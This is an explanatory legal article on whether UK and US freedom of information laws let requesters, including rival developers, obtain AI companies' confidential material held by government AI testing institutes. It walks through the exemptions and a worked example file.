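# Freedom of information laws and AI companies' trade secrets held by government testers

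## What government AI testers hold and how disclosure requests work

Freedom of information laws give people a right to request information that public bodies hold, and they don't have to give a reason. The public body must release the information or cite an exemption, which is a legal ground for withholding it.

Freedom of information laws have always applied to business secrets, because companies give governments a lot of confidential material. Drug makers, for example, file unpublished trial data to win approval for a medicine. Since 2023, developers of advanced AI have given government testers early access to unreleased models, along with documents about how those models work. Some of that material is likely to count as a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. Anyone, including a rival developer, may ask the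 government for it.

### The two institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. It studies what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards hold up. AISI states on its website that it has over 100 technical staff. The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that it had tested over 30 models by April 2026.

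For most of its life AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that in July 2026 the Prime Minister redistributed DSIT's functions among other departments and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. The move changes where to send a request but not the right to make one, because the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (the UK Act) covers government departments in general and AISI has always been part of one. DSIT treated AISI's affairs as open to requests while it was responsible for them. In September 2024 someone asked about the guest list criteria and budget for an AISI conference in San Francisco, and a week later DSIT's *Response* (2024) provided part of the information under the UK Act.

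Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. It took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, but its published assessments still use the older initials. The Commerce Department is a federal agency, so the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (the US Act) applies to it and everything inside it. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

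Companies deal with both institutes by choice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the British system. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations. An AI developer that dislikes the disclosure rules can therefore share less with AISI or CAISI, whereas a drug maker must file its data if it wants to sell the drug.

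### What is in the files

The institutes' own accounts of their work point to four kinds of material.

Some documents come from companies. AISI assesses developers' safeguards, which are the measures that stop a model from helping with things like cyberattacks. This is hard to do well unless the developer explains how the safeguards work. A developer might also send its own test results or technical instructions for accessing the model.

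Testers also produce their own material, such as scores, records of test sessions, test questions and reports. These can be as sensitive as anything a company sends. In another parliamentary answer, also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said AISI's testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities in developers' models. Even if a civil servant wrote the list of those vulnerabilities, it describes weaknesses in a private company's product, and the company may care more about that list than about its own documents.

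Testers also hold correspondence about scheduling, meetings and feedback. When the US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it planned to advise both companies on safety improvements in close collaboration with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Both governments may therefore hold records of the same finding, so someone whose request fails in the UK can try again in the US under a different law.

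Last come the agreements themselves, which set the terms on which a company grants access and a tester keeps its secrets.

Some files contain no company secrets. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Testing such a model requires no agreement with its developer and no confidential documents, so the file may hold only the government's own work. Senator Ted Budd praised CAISI for publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). But according to ABC News, by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports. A request under the US Freedom of Information Act may be the only way for an outsider to get unpublished results.

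### Making a request in Britain

Section 1 of the UK Act gives "any person" the right to request information, including companies and people living abroad. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which decides complaints about refused requests, quotes that phrase in its guidance to officials, *Determining whether we hold information*. The request must be in writing, which can mean an email, and must include a name and an address for the reply. Officials treat release to one person as release to the world, so they generally have to ignore who is asking and why, even if the requester is a competitor of the company that supplied the document.

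The request has to go to the public body. Private businesses are not directly subject to the UK Act, as the business guide *The Freedom of Information (FOI) Act* explains, so people cannot use it to demand papers from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They can ask AISI for information those companies have given it.

The department must then tell the requester whether it holds the information and, unless an exemption applies, provide it. It usually has to say whether it holds the information even when it withholds the contents. But confirming that it holds test results for a model the developer has not announced would reveal that the model exists. The UK Act lets a department avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny that it holds information when the answer would itself reveal exempt information.

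The department must normally reply within 20 working days. It may take longer if the exemption requires a public interest test, which weighs the public interest in withholding the information against the public interest in releasing it. It may also refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, equivalent to 24 hours of staff time at the official rate. A request for "everything you have on OpenAI" would probably be refused on that ground before anyone considered trade secrets. If the department refuses under an exemption, it must send a refusal notice that names the exemption, explains why it applies and tells the requester how to complain.

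The requester first complains to the department, which conducts an internal review. The requester can then complain free of charge to the ICO, which issues a binding decision. Either side can appeal within 28 days to the First-tier Tribunal, which can re-examine the facts and substitute its own decision. Further appeals, which need permission and can only be on points of law, go to the Upper Tribunal and then to the Court of Appeal. The submitter (the company that gave the government the information) has no appeal of its own, though it can ask to join the tribunal case. A Cabinet minister can override an order that a government department release information, but the Supreme Court sharply narrowed that power in 2015, in a case about Prince Charles's letters to ministers.

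The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 abolishes the office of Information Commissioner and transfers its functions to a new body, the Information Commission. The government planned the transfer for spring 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026). References to the Commissioner in existing law will mean the new body, according to the ICO's *The Information Commission* (2025), so the route for complaints stays the same.

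### Making a request in the United States

The US Act also lets "any person" request records, citizen or not, and again that includes companies. The one exception is that intelligence agencies may not release records to foreign governments or their representatives. NIST is not an intelligence agency, so the exception does not apply to requests to CAISI. A requester's motive rarely matters, except that people asking for commercial purposes pay more in fees.

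Under the US Act, the agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, and can take ten more in unusual circumstances, such as a need to consult another agency. Agencies often miss these deadlines. An agency that refuses must give its reasons and tell the requester about the right to appeal to the head of the agency. The requester has at least 90 days to appeal. A federal mediation office can help at this stage but cannot order anything. An agency can also decline to say whether it has the records at all. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a secret CIA ship at issue in an early case.

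If the appeal fails, the requester can sue in a federal district court. A requester can also sue without appealing if the agency has missed the first deadline. The judge considers the matter afresh, and the agency has to justify what it withheld. It usually does so with a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it.

Requesters in Britain and the United States can start without a lawyer. After a refusal, a British requester can have a regulator examine the documents and decide the case for free, while an American requester has to sue. That favours news organisations, campaign groups and companies over private individuals, and a rival AI developer could easily afford a lawsuit.

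### Information "held" and "agency records"

An exemption matters only if the law covers the material in the first place. The UK Act covers information "held" by a public authority. Under section 3(2), this means information that the authority holds "otherwise than on behalf of another person", and also information that someone else holds on the authority's behalf. If AISI paid a contractor to run tests, results that the contractor kept for AISI would count.

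Whether an authority "holds" information depends on more than physical possession. In a 2011 case about animal research at Newcastle University, the tribunals treated "hold" as an ordinary word that requires an appropriate connection between the authority and the information. The Upper Tribunal considered the question again in 2026, in *Dr Jesús Antonio Siller Farfán v The Information Commissioner*. Farfán had asked the University of Central Lancashire for a professor's correspondence about another university. The Commissioner found that any such messages would concern the professor's separate role on the board of an employers' association. The university had no use for them and no permission to use them, so it would be holding them for the association. 5 Essex Chambers' *Do Public Authorities 'Hold' All Information on their Computer Systems?* (2026) reports that the tribunal rejected Farfán's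 argument that an authority holds everything stored on its computer systems.

An AI company might rely on that ruling to argue that AISI holds its confidential documents only on the company's behalf. The argument looks weak because AISI takes in those documents to do its own work with them, whereas the university had no use for the professor's messages.

The US Act covers "agency records", and the leading test for these comes from the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts*. A publisher of tax news had asked the Justice Department for its copies of court rulings in tax cases. The Court held that an agency must have created or obtained the material and must control it when the request arrives. The department's copies met both conditions, even though courts had written the rulings. A document can therefore fall under the Act even if a company wrote it.

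An agency does not obtain a document merely by having a right to see it, however. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), researchers had kept the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study. The government was entitled to request the data but never did, so the Court held that they were not agency records. Model weights are in much the same position when they stay on the developer's servers and CAISI staff send the model questions over the internet.

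Control is the harder condition to apply. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, looks at four things:

- whether the document's creator meant to keep or give up control over it;
- whether the agency can use and dispose of it as it sees fit;
- how far agency staff have read it or relied on it;
- how far it has become part of the agency's filing system.

A company can influence the first two through its contract, for instance with a clause saying that the document remains its property and must be returned after testing. It has much less influence over the other two once testers start work. A return clause also matters because both laws apply to what the authority has around the time of the request, so a document returned a month earlier is normally out of reach. Under the UK Act, it is a crime to destroy a document after a request arrives in order to prevent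 its release.

In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The US Act does not cover the President's immediate staff, or White House units whose only job is to advise and assist the President. It does cover White House offices with functions of their own, and a court ruled in 1971 that the predecessor of Kratsios's office was one of them. Moving the officials should not by itself take CAISI's existing records out of the US Act. But the Act would not cover an email that exists only in the files of a close presidential adviser, though it would cover a copy at NIST.

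### An example file

In this invented example, a developer gives a government tester early access to an unreleased model. A rival developer then asks the tester for everything it has on that model, and the tester finds the five documents below.

| Document | Who wrote it | Why the rival might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model's safeguards | The developer | To copy the design, or learn where it is weak |
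| Table of the model's test scores | The tester | To see how its own models compare |
| Email giving the planned release date | The developer | To time its own launch |
| Access agreement | Both, jointly | To negotiate better terms for itself |
| Private test questions | The tester | To train its own model on the answers |

Under the tests above, all five are probably "held" in Britain and "agency records" in the United States, so the tester would need an exemption for anything it wanted to withhold. The safeguards description is the most likely to cause a dispute over whether it meets these tests, particularly in the United States if the developer keeps control of it under the access agreement. How the developer shared the description could matter more than the wording of any agreement. If the developer had only shown it on a screen at its own offices, the tester would have no copy to release,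 though any notes its staff took would still be in its files.

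## What the UK Act lets the tester withhold

The UK Act has no exemption specifically for AI, so officials who want to withhold AISI's files have to rely on its exemptions for business secrets, research, intelligence and diplomacy. Several of these can apply to the same page, and some are much easier to use than others.

Officials must also apply the exemptions to the information in a document, not to the document as a whole. In a 2020 case, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency argued that it should not have to go through a confidential document line by line. The Upper Tribunal disagreed, according to the ICO's *What else do you need to consider?* AISI therefore can't withhold a whole 40-page report just because three of its pages are sensitive.

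### Absolute and qualified exemptions

If an absolute exemption applies, the department can withhold the information without applying the public interest test. If a qualified exemption applies, it must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Of the exemptions most relevant to AISI, section 2(3) of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* lists only section 23 (security bodies) and section 41 (information obtained in confidence) as absolute.

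Some exemptions also require the department to show that release would cause harm, which the Act calls "prejudice". For these, the ICO follows three steps from a 2006 tribunal decision, *Hogan and Oxford City Council v Information Commissioner*. As the ICO's *Information intended for future publication and research information (sections 22 and 22A)* (2024) explains, the department must:

1. show that the harm would affect an interest the exemption protects;
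2. show that the harm is "real, actual or of substance" and that release would cause it;
3. decide how likely the harm is.

If the department claims that release "would" cause harm, the harm must be more likely than not. If it claims only that release "would be likely to" cause harm, the probability can be below 50%, but the risk must still be real and significant. A less likely harm carries less weight in the public interest test.

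Other exemptions are "class-based", meaning information is exempt because of what it is. The ICO's *The prejudice test* (2013) puts trade secrets in this group, along with confidential information from foreign governments.

| Section | What it covers | Public interest test? | Must the department show harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22A | Continuing research | Yes | Yes, to the research, the individuals taking part or a public authority |
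| 23 | Information from or about security bodies | No | No |
| 24 | National security | Yes | Withholding must be reasonably necessary to protect national security |
| 27(1) | Relations with other countries | Yes | Yes |
| 27(2) | Confidential information from another country | Yes | No |
| 41 | Information obtained in confidence | No, but a similar weighing takes place | Yes, if the information is commercial |
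| 43(1) | Trade secrets | Yes | No |
| 43(2) | Commercial interests | Yes | Yes |

### Trade secrets and commercial harm

The UK Act does not define a trade secret, and the ICO takes its definition from regulations made in 2018. The information must not be generally known to people in the field, it must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. A tribunal said in 2010 that the term suggests "something technical, unique and achieved with a degree of difficulty and investment". A developer's method of training a model to refuse dangerous requests could well qualify. A launch date could also qualify, since the ICO's examples include plans for new products, but the ICO considers business secrets less likely to qualify than technical ones.

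Section 43(1) exempts trade secrets without any proof of harm. But the exemption is qualified, so officials could in principle have to release a trade secret if the public interest required it.

Section 43(2) is broader. It covers any information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests, no matter who wrote it. It could therefore cover AISI's own finding that a model is easy to trick into helping with a cyberattack, if releasing that finding would lead customers to switch to another model.

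AISI would have to show how disclosure would cause commercial harm. In a 2018 case about Teesside airport, the tribunal gave the example of a widget manufacturer, for whom it would not be enough to say that widgets are a competitive business. The manufacturer would need to show, for instance, that the information revealed a cheap way of making widgets that its competitors didn't know about. An AI developer would likewise need to explain what a rival could do with a particular test score.

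This explanation has to come from the developer. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), someone had asked about the terms on which Ryanair used the council's airport. The council argued that release would harm Ryanair, but it had not asked Ryanair. The tribunal said it could imagine an airline having good reasons to object, but it refused to speculate and rejected the argument.

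A 2009 case is even closer to AISI's position. The Central Office of Information wanted to withhold its evaluations of companies' bids for a contract. The tribunal disregarded the claim that release would harm the bidders because none of them had given evidence of it. AISI's test results are also a public body's assessments of private companies, and AISI would need evidence from those companies within the 20 working days it has to answer a request. AISI makes the final decision, whatever the developer wants. The ICO says officials should not make up commercial arguments on behalf of a developer that has no objection.

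Under the public interest test, the ICO sees a strong case for releasing information that helps protect people from unsafe products. But a tribunal found in 2012 that revealing one company's commercial secrets can make a whole market less competitive, which also harms the public. Officials judge commercial harm as of the date a request arrives, so a document that AISI can withhold in response to a March request may no longer be sensitive when another request arrives in September.

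### Documents that a company provides in confidence

Section 41 usually gives companies' own documents stronger protection. It applies if AISI obtained the information from someone else and releasing it would be an "actionable" breach of confidence, meaning that someone could sue AISI and would probably win. According to the ICO's *How do you apply section 41?*, a merely arguable claim isn't enough.

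The courts' usual test for breach of confidence comes from *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*, a 1969 case about a moped engine. It has three parts:

- the information must have the "necessary quality of confidence", so it can't be trivial or public knowledge;
- the recipient must have received it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it confidential;
- the recipient must use it without permission.

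For commercial information, the department must also show that release would harm the company. A tribunal confirmed this in 2010, in a case about information on the condition of university buildings that universities had voluntarily given to the body that then funded them in England. The tribunal accepted that the information was confidential but still required proof that disclosure would harm the universities. AI developers also share information voluntarily, so they should expect the same requirement.

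An unpublished description of a model's safeguards would probably pass the *Coco* test, because it is valuable and secret, a reasonable official would realise that the developer expected confidentiality, and a competitor or attacker could exploit it. Marking the description "confidential" helps but is not enough on its own. In 2023 a tribunal rejected the Home Office's claim that it owed a duty of confidence over a drugs report marked that way. The advisory council that sent the report had a working agreement with the Home Office that assumed openness, and nobody had explained why this report should be different.

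Although section 41 is absolute, the public interest still matters, because a company can't win a breach of confidence claim if the disclosure was justified in the public interest. Under section 43, the department must release the information unless the case for withholding it is stronger, whereas under section 41 it must keep the information confidential unless the case for release is strong enough to justify breaking a confidence.

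This defence can succeed when disclosure would expose wrongdoing or correct a false impression. The ICO gives the example of a police force that calls its new breathalyser incredibly accurate while leaked documents from the supplier suggest otherwise. Releasing the documents could be justified because the public has been misled. A similar argument might apply if a developer advertised its safeguards as very reliable after giving AISI documents showing that they often failed.

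The defence does not require misconduct, either. In 2001 the Court of Appeal refused to stop the Mayor of London from publishing a redacted version of a report in which a consultant doubted whether a plan for the London Underground was good value. The transport bodies behind the plan had argued that publication would breach the confidence they owed to bidders.

Disclosure must also be proportionate. In 2022 a tribunal upheld a Welsh health board's refusal to release staff interviews from an investigation into a mental health unit. The investigation report, which quoted the interviews anonymously, was about to come out, and the tribunal thought it met most of the public interest in disclosure. AISI would likewise find it easier to keep a company's documents confidential if it had published a frank account of what was in them.

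AISI moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. A government department cannot use section 41 for confidential information that originated in another department. But the ICO's *What if you are a government department?* explains that both departments still owe a duty to an outsider who originally supplied the information. Documents that developers gave AISI when it was part of DSIT should therefore keep their protection.

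### AISI's own results and its contracts

Section 41 doesn't normally cover information that a department has produced itself, because the department has not "obtained" it from anyone. The ICO applied this rule when someone asked about the culture department's entry in a workplace ranking run by the charity Stonewall. The department's own submission fell outside section 41, but the rating it received from Stonewall met the "obtained" condition. By the same logic, a test score that a developer sends to AISI meets that condition, but a score that AISI calculates itself normally doesn't.

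Section 41 could, however, cover parts of AISI's own work that reveal what a company said in confidence. In 2008 a tribunal accepted that the section could cover officials' notes of meetings with the Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby group, because the information in them came from the lobby group. If an AISI report describes a hidden filter to explain how testers got past it, section 41 could cover that passage. AISI's conclusion that the filter is inadequate would be harder to protect. In a case about an NHS England report, the ICO similarly treated the information from local health bodies as obtained from others but the conclusions as NHS England's own.

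A developer could try to stretch the exception further. The ICO accepts that section 41 can cover an X-ray taken by a hospital, because the image records confidential information about the patient. The developer might argue that it gave AISI an unreleased model in confidence, and that the test scores likewise record confidential information about the model. This argument has some force before launch, when hardly anyone outside the company can know what the model does. It gets much weaker once the public can run their own tests. Even before launch, a score depends on AISI's choice of questions and marking scheme, which makes it look more like NHS England's conclusions than an X-ray.

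AISI would have a stronger case under section 43(2), which applies regardless of who produced the information. However, it would have to get evidence of commercial harm and carry out the public interest test.

Contracts also tend to fall outside section 41. In a 2008 case about an NHS recruitment service, the Department of Health argued that it had obtained the terms of a contract from the contractor, which had drafted them. The tribunal found that the two sides had agreed the terms together, so neither had obtained them from the other. In *Derry*, the tribunal held that section 41 did not apply even though the council and Ryanair had never signed a formal contract and the terms were in a fax from Ryanair marked "private and confidential". It treated the fax as a contract because both sides had done business on those terms.

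An access agreement between AISI and a developer would probably get the same treatment, even if the developer's lawyers wrote all of it. A technical annex could be different, because a detailed description of how a company's product works is still information from that company.

Public authorities such as AISI cannot contract out of the UK Act by promising secrecy, and the ICO tells them not to give blanket assurances of confidentiality. A confidentiality clause is useful evidence of the company's concerns when it signed, but AISI would still have to ask for the company's views when a request arrived. AISI would also have to go through the agreement clause by clause to decide what to withhold. In 2011 a tribunal rejected Channel 4's attempt to withhold its entire distribution agreement with Sky under section 43.

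### Unfinished research

Section 22A, which Parliament added in 2014, protects information from an ongoing research programme if someone intends to publish a report of the research and early release is likely to cause harm. The ICO defines research as a systematic investigation intended to establish facts or reach new conclusions, and AISI's model testing seems to fit.

Section 22A can apply even if the planned report will not include the requested information. AISI could therefore use it to withhold raw session records that it never means to publish, as long as it plans to publish a report on the work. The older section 22 covers only information that the department had already decided to publish when the request arrived.

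But section 22A covers only harm to the research programme, an individual taking part in it, the authority holding the information or an authority that plans to publish the report. A developer is not an individual, so its lost sales would not count. AISI could argue that the programme would suffer because the developer would stop cooperating, but it would need evidence.

In the public interest test, the ICO favours letting researchers finish their work and have it checked before outsiders examine it. A 2013 tribunal took the same view when it allowed Queen Mary University of London to rely on section 22 to withhold data from a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome. The protection ends when the programme has finished and all the planned reports are out. If AISI tests a model only to advise its developer, with no intention of publishing a report, section 22A doesn't apply.

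### National security, intelligence agencies and other governments

Some test results would be dangerous to release. If AISI finds a way to make a model write effective malware, its notes may amount to instructions for doing so. Section 24 covers information that the government needs to withhold to safeguard national security. The ICO's *Section 24* extends this to guarding against a cyberattack that causes widespread disruption to public services.

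"Needs" here means that withholding is reasonably necessary. In its detailed guidance, also headed *Section 24*, the ICO places this between useful and absolutely essential. A connection with national security isn't enough, but the department doesn't have to show a direct or immediate threat. It can take account of what hostile people might already know. In 2011 a tribunal allowed the Ministry of Defence to withhold a report on a visit to an enriched uranium facility in the United States, because someone might combine the technical details with other information to build a nuclear weapon. AISI could make a similar argument for withholding questions that test whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

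The public interest test still applies, but a severe harm can weigh heavily in favour of withholding information even if the harm is unlikely. In 2010, a tribunal ruling on a request for the government's instructions to airports on searching certain passengers accepted that even a small risk of helping terrorists attack a plane made a very strong case for secrecy.

A Cabinet minister or one of the government's senior law officers can sign a certificate stating that section 24 applies. The certificate is conclusive on that point unless someone successfully appeals, but the department must still weigh the public interest. A certificate can describe information in general terms and cover information that does not yet exist, so one certificate might cover a whole category of AISI's future results.

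Section 23 is simpler and much stronger. It covers anything that MI5, MI6, GCHQ or another listed security body supplied, directly or indirectly, and anything that relates to one of them. The authority doesn't have to show harm or apply a public interest test, except for old records in the National Archives. Even harmless material, such as a GCHQ tweet, is exempt. AISI isn't on the list. But if the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, wrote some of the questions for a hacking test, section 23 would cover those questions.

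Section 23 would not necessarily cover the rest of the file. Tribunals read "relates to" broadly enough to include indirect connections, but the ICO's guidance *Section 23* says departments should separate out material whose link to a security body is too remote. In a case about a drone strike that killed two British citizens in Syria, the Upper Tribunal separated legal analysis of the government's decision from the parts of the advice that section 23 covered. The analysis stayed secret only because other exemptions applied.

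Section 27 matters because AISI works with its American counterpart, CAISI. The ICO's *Section 27* distinguishes harm to British interests abroad, under section 27(1), from information obtained in confidence from another state, under section 27(2). The Act defines a state to include any organ of its government, so results that CAISI sent to AISI in confidence would fall under section 27(2), and AISI wouldn't need to show harm. Section 27(2) wouldn't cover results that AISI produced itself and sent to CAISI, so AISI would have to show under section 27(1) that releasing them was likely to damage relations with the United States.

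### Refusing to say whether information exists

Most of these exemptions have their own rule on when a department can "neither confirm nor deny" that it holds information. Under section 23 the refusal is absolute, but under section 24 the department must apply the public interest test, as the ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact* explains. Under section 41 it can refuse if answering would be an actionable breach of confidence. Under section 43 it can refuse only if answering would be likely to cause commercial harm, and it needs evidence from the company and must weigh the public interest.

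Suppose a rival asks AISI for "all test results for Company X's next model". If AISI confirmed that it had results, it would reveal that the model exists. A denial could be just as useful to the rival, because it would suggest that the model isn't ready or that Company X has not given AISI access. Refusing to say either way protects secrets only if AISI does so consistently, because if it refused only when it had results, people would soon learn to read a refusal as a yes.

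Departments still cannot refuse every awkward question. The ICO expects them to explain why a consistent refusal is necessary, and it treats narrow requests differently from general ones. AISI would struggle to justify refusing to say whether it holds figures on how many models it has tested, especially as a minister has told Parliament that the number is over 30. The judgment in *Edward Williams v The Information Commissioner & Anor* records that in July 2024 the Commissioner rejected the Foreign Office's reliance on sections 23 and 24 to avoid saying whether it held more information. He did let it withhold most of a briefing for the Prime Minister under section 27.

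### The 2025 ruling on combining exemptions

In July 2025, the Supreme Court settled what should happen when several qualified exemptions apply but none is strong enough on its own to justify secrecy.

The case began in 2017, when a journalist called Montague asked the trade department about groups working on post-Brexit trade deals. The department withheld some of the information on two grounds, international relations and the development of government policy. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Department for Business and Trade v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the justices ruled by three to two that officials should add together the public interests behind all the qualified exemptions that apply.

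Suppose the public interest in releasing a document is worth five points, the commercial case for withholding it three and the security case four, although officials do not use numbers in practice. If officials considered each exemption separately, they would have to release the document, because five is more than either three or four. Under the Supreme Court's approach, they can withhold it because the two cases for withholding add up to seven.

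Lord Sales and Lord Burrows, who wrote the majority judgment, pointed out that the Act refers to "the public interest" and to "all the circumstances of the case". Everyone agreed that officials should count every reason for release. The majority saw no good reason to ignore some of the reasons for secrecy when Parliament had recognised them. Lord Richards and Sir Declan Morgan disagreed. They thought "the exemption" meant one particular exemption, and noted that nobody had relied on the combined approach before this case. They also worried that departments would stop weighing each exemption carefully and make a broad overall judgment instead. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers concluded in *Supreme Court Narrows the Route To FOI Disclosure* (2025) that the ruling makes it harder to get information from public bodies.

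AISI can now weigh the harms covered by different exemptions together against the public interest in disclosure. This could matter a lot, because releasing a list of a model's weaknesses can cause several kinds of harm. It might drive away the developer's customers (section 43), help attackers (section 24) and disrupt unfinished research (section 22A). If AISI found the weaknesses in joint work with CAISI, release might also damage relations with the United States (section 27). AISI can also weigh such harms together when deciding whether to refuse to confirm or deny that it holds the information.

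Under the ruling, each exemption must still apply in its own right before its public interest counts, so AISI can't combine four weak claims into a strong one. It also shouldn't count the same harm twice under different exemptions. If its only security argument is that developers will stop cooperating, and it makes the same argument under section 22A, there is only one harm to weigh. The ruling doesn't affect sections 23 and 41, which were never subject to the public interest test.

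### The example file under the UK Act

In this example, the rival's request reaches AISI a month before the developer launches the model. AISI confirms that it holds the five documents and then has to decide what to do with each.

AISI could almost certainly withhold most of the safeguards description under section 41, because the developer supplied it in confidence and a competitor could copy the design. If section 41 did not apply, AISI could turn to section 43, and section 24 might cover any details that would help someone carry out a serious attack. AISI would still have to release any parts that the developer had already made public. The main danger for the developer is the public interest defence, particularly if the description contradicts what the developer has told its customers.

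AISI's grounds for withholding the table of test scores are much easier to dispute. AISI produced the table, so section 41 probably doesn't apply unless the scores reveal something the developer said in confidence. AISI would rely on section 43(2), with evidence from the developer, and on section 22A if it planned to publish a report. Before the model's launch, those two sections together would probably be enough. A year later, with the model on sale and the report published, AISI might have to release the scores, apart from any that would help attackers. The public interest in release would be strongest if the scores showed that a widely used model was dangerous.

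AISI can easily justify withholding the release date in the email before the launch. The developer provided the date in confidence and a rival could use it to time its own launch, so sections 41 and 43 both fit. Neither would justify withholding the date from someone who asked after the launch. If the rest of the email contains nothing sensitive, AISI should black out the date and any personal details covered by data protection law, and release the remainder.

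Under *Derry*, the access agreement is the hardest of the developer's secrets to keep, because AISI could not rely on section 41 for the negotiated terms. It would have to ask the developer which clauses would cause commercial harm if disclosed, and why. A clause revealing how testers connect to the developer's systems would probably stay secret, but AISI would have to disclose standard wording about notice periods or governing law. The rival wants better terms for itself, which gives the developer some grounds to object, but the developer would have to say which terms give it an advantage and how disclosure would remove that advantage.

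AISI has to protect its own interests when it withholds private test questions. Section 43(2) can cover a public authority's commercial interests, and in 2009 a tribunal accepted that a university had such interests in its teaching materials because it competed for students. AISI does not compete to sell anything, so it would struggle to make the same case. Section 22A fits better, since developers could train their models on the answers and ruin the test. Questions about weapons or hacking could also come under section 24, or under section 31, which covers harm to the prevention of crime. If AISI did not plan to publish a report, it could turn to section 36, which covers harm to "the effective conduct of public affairs", but only if a minister gave a reasonable opinion that such harm was likely.

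A rival would probably get parts of the agreement and a few harmless lines from the other documents. It would do better to ask again after the launch, when AISI would have fewer grounds for withholding the scores.

### How Parliament could change AISI's position

Parliament has already kept one new science body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, outside the UK Act. A 2022 Act created the agency, which funds high-risk research, and Parliament left it off the list of public authorities in Schedule 1 to the UK Act. Ministers argued that a small agency should not have to spend its time answering information requests. People can still ask government departments and universities for their records of dealings with the agency.

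AISI has never needed its own entry in the schedule, because the schedule covers government departments. If Parliament made AISI a separate body, it would have to decide whether to add AISI to the schedule. The argument about paperwork would be harder to make this time, because AISI assesses the safety of widely used products, and the public has a more obvious interest in its findings than in an agency's research grants. Section 7 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* also lets ministers take the narrower step of making an order that limits the Act's coverage of a listed body to certain kinds of information.

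Parliament could instead leave AISI under the Act and give it a legal duty of secrecy. Section 44 exempts any information that another law forbids a public authority to disclose. The exemption is absolute, so officials do not have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. The Financial Conduct Authority relies on it to withhold much of the confidential information it receives from financial firms. Ministers set AISI up without legislation, so it began with no such duty of its own. The House of Commons business committee has since called AISI's lack of statutory powers a gap in the British system. A bill to fill that gap could also forbid AISI to disclose what companies give it, which would bring those documents under section 44.

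## What the US Act lets the tester withhold

The US Act protects documents that a developer gives CAISI more firmly than the UK Act protects those given to AISI, but it leaves CAISI with fewer ways to withhold its own test results.

Most of the US Act's nine exemptions have no public interest test. Judges weigh the public interest when release would invade someone's privacy, but they can't order CAISI to release a company's trade secret on the grounds that the public would benefit from seeing it. As in Britain, agencies must still release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

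Four exemptions matter most for CAISI:

| Exemption | What it covers | Could it cover CAISI's own test results? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | Yes, if an official classifies them |
| 3 | Information that another law protects | Yes, for up to five years, if the testing took place under a cooperative research agreement |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government | Mainly where they reveal something that came from the developer |
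| 5 | Internal advice and drafts | Usually not the scores themselves |

### Trade secrets

Exemption 4 covers "trade secrets" and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person" if that information is "privileged or confidential". Until 1983 almost every court treated any information that gave a business a competitive advantage as a trade secret, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption. That year the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, adopted a narrower definition in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA*, a case about safety data on lenses implanted in the eye. The court defined a trade secret as "a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that a business uses to make its products and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The secret must also relate directly to the production process.

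In 2001 the same court held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets under this definition, because they described the finished product rather than how the manufacturer made it. By that reasoning, a method of training a model to refuse dangerous requests could be a trade secret, but the model's score on a hacking test could not.

A company can also give up its protection. In a 2002 case about blueprints for an aircraft first built in 1935, the federal appeals court in Denver said that documents stop being secret once their owner has allowed the government to release them.

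### Commercial information

The narrow definition of a trade secret does only limited harm to developers, because the tester can also withhold confidential commercial information, which is a much larger category. Courts give "commercial" its ordinary meaning and usually accept that information is commercial if the company has a commercial interest in it. "Privileged" information is mostly legal advice, such as an email asking a company's lawyer about a contract.

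However, the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2023 that information must be commercial in itself, so it is not enough that disclosing it would have commercial consequences. A trial judge in Washington had earlier ruled that embarrassment or damage to a company's reputation is not enough either.

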